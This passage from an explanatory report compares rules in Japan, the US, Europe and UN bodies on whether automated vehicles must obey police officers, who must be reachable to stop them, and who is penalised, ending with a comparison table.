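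In Japan, after a crash, the supervisor must notify the fire service and the police, and the operator must send staff to the scene. American rules require less, since a company can satisfy California's with a telephone line. Sending staff is easy for a shuttle on a short route. It would be expensive for lorries between Tokyo and Osaka, about 500 km apart, because the operator would need staff at several points along the motorway.

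The commission can give the operator instructions and suspend or cancel its permission, and the local police chief can suspend it provisionally. Individuals who neglect their own duties under the Act can also commit offences. The first service, a group of small carts in the town of Eiheiji, stopped for more than four months after one touched a parked bicycle in October 2023, although no one was hurt. An American company would find that response severe, but a town can do without a cart service more easily than shippers can do without a trucking route.

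### The Vienna Convention and the UN rules

The oldest of these duties is in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which Germany and the United Kingdom have joined. Article 6 requires road users to promptly obey all instructions from officials directing traffic, and gives those instructions priority over signs, signals, markings and traffic rules. Officials must be easy to identify from a distance, by day and night.

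The article also recommends three signals for national laws:

- An arm raised upright means stop, for everyone except drivers who can no longer do so safely.
- An arm or arms stretched out horizontally mean stop, for traffic that would cut across the direction they indicate.
- A swinging red light means stop, for the road users it is aimed at.

These would be a good starting point for the objective tests that NHTSA wants to write. American officers do not have to use them, because the United States, like Japan, belongs to the 1949 convention and has not joined the 1968 one.

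The Vienna Convention also requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under Article 34 *bis*, in force since July 2022, a vehicle meets this requirement while using an ADS that complies with the technical rules and the traffic legislation of the country it is in. The article does not specify who must obey an official when the ADS is driving, so each country has to decide that itself.

WP.29, a UN forum that writes technical rules for vehicles, announced on 24 June 2026 that it had approved a global technical regulation on automated driving systems and changes to about 90 existing rules, according to Covington. The delegations of the US, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK supported the regulation.

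A country that votes for the regulation has to put it through its own rule-making process but need not adopt it. Covington expects that process to be long and uncertain in the United States. European countries and Japan mostly use a separate UN agreement, under which governments recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A regulation under that agreement normally takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies its members, so one adopted in June 2026 could not bind manufacturers before the end of the year.

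The drafts behind the UN rules call for an ADS to respond to priority vehicles such as ambulances and to follow local traffic law, which includes the duty to obey officials. An approval authority would judge this from the manufacturer's safety case, an audit of its safety management, and tests on tracks and roads. The drafts did not set a pass mark for recognizing an officer's arm signals, so two countries could apply the same rule and accept quite different performance.

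### The duties side by side

| Law or proposal | Must the vehicle obey an officer? | Must somebody be reachable? | Can that person stop it? | Who faces the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law, end of 2026 | Yes, through state traffic law | No | No rule | Mostly whoever state law names |
| BUILD America 250 Act (committee version) | Left to later standards | Qualified remote staff in the US, with no response time | Not specified | The company, with violations in a public database |
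| SELF DRIVE Act (January draft) | The ADS must be able to respond to emergency personnel and follow traffic law | No | Only a passenger can | The manufacturer, for lacking a safety case |
| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | NHTSA would set the standard | Yes, within 30 seconds | Not specified, but officials can keep vehicles out of an area | The company, through civil penalties |
| Germany | Yes | Yes, a technical supervisor | Yes, at any time | The keeper, and the supervisor for personal breaches |
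| Britain | Yes, judged as if a person were in control | Yes, a licensed operator; details to come | Depends on rules still to come | The authorised company and the operator |
| Japan | Yes, with the supervisor's help if needed | Yes, a supervisor on board or remote | Yes, by ending the automated operation | The operator, and the supervisor for personal breaches |
| Vienna Convention | Yes | No | No | Left to each country |
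| UN technical rules (as drafted) | Yes, through local traffic law | Left mainly to each country | Left mainly to each country | The manufacturer, through its approval |
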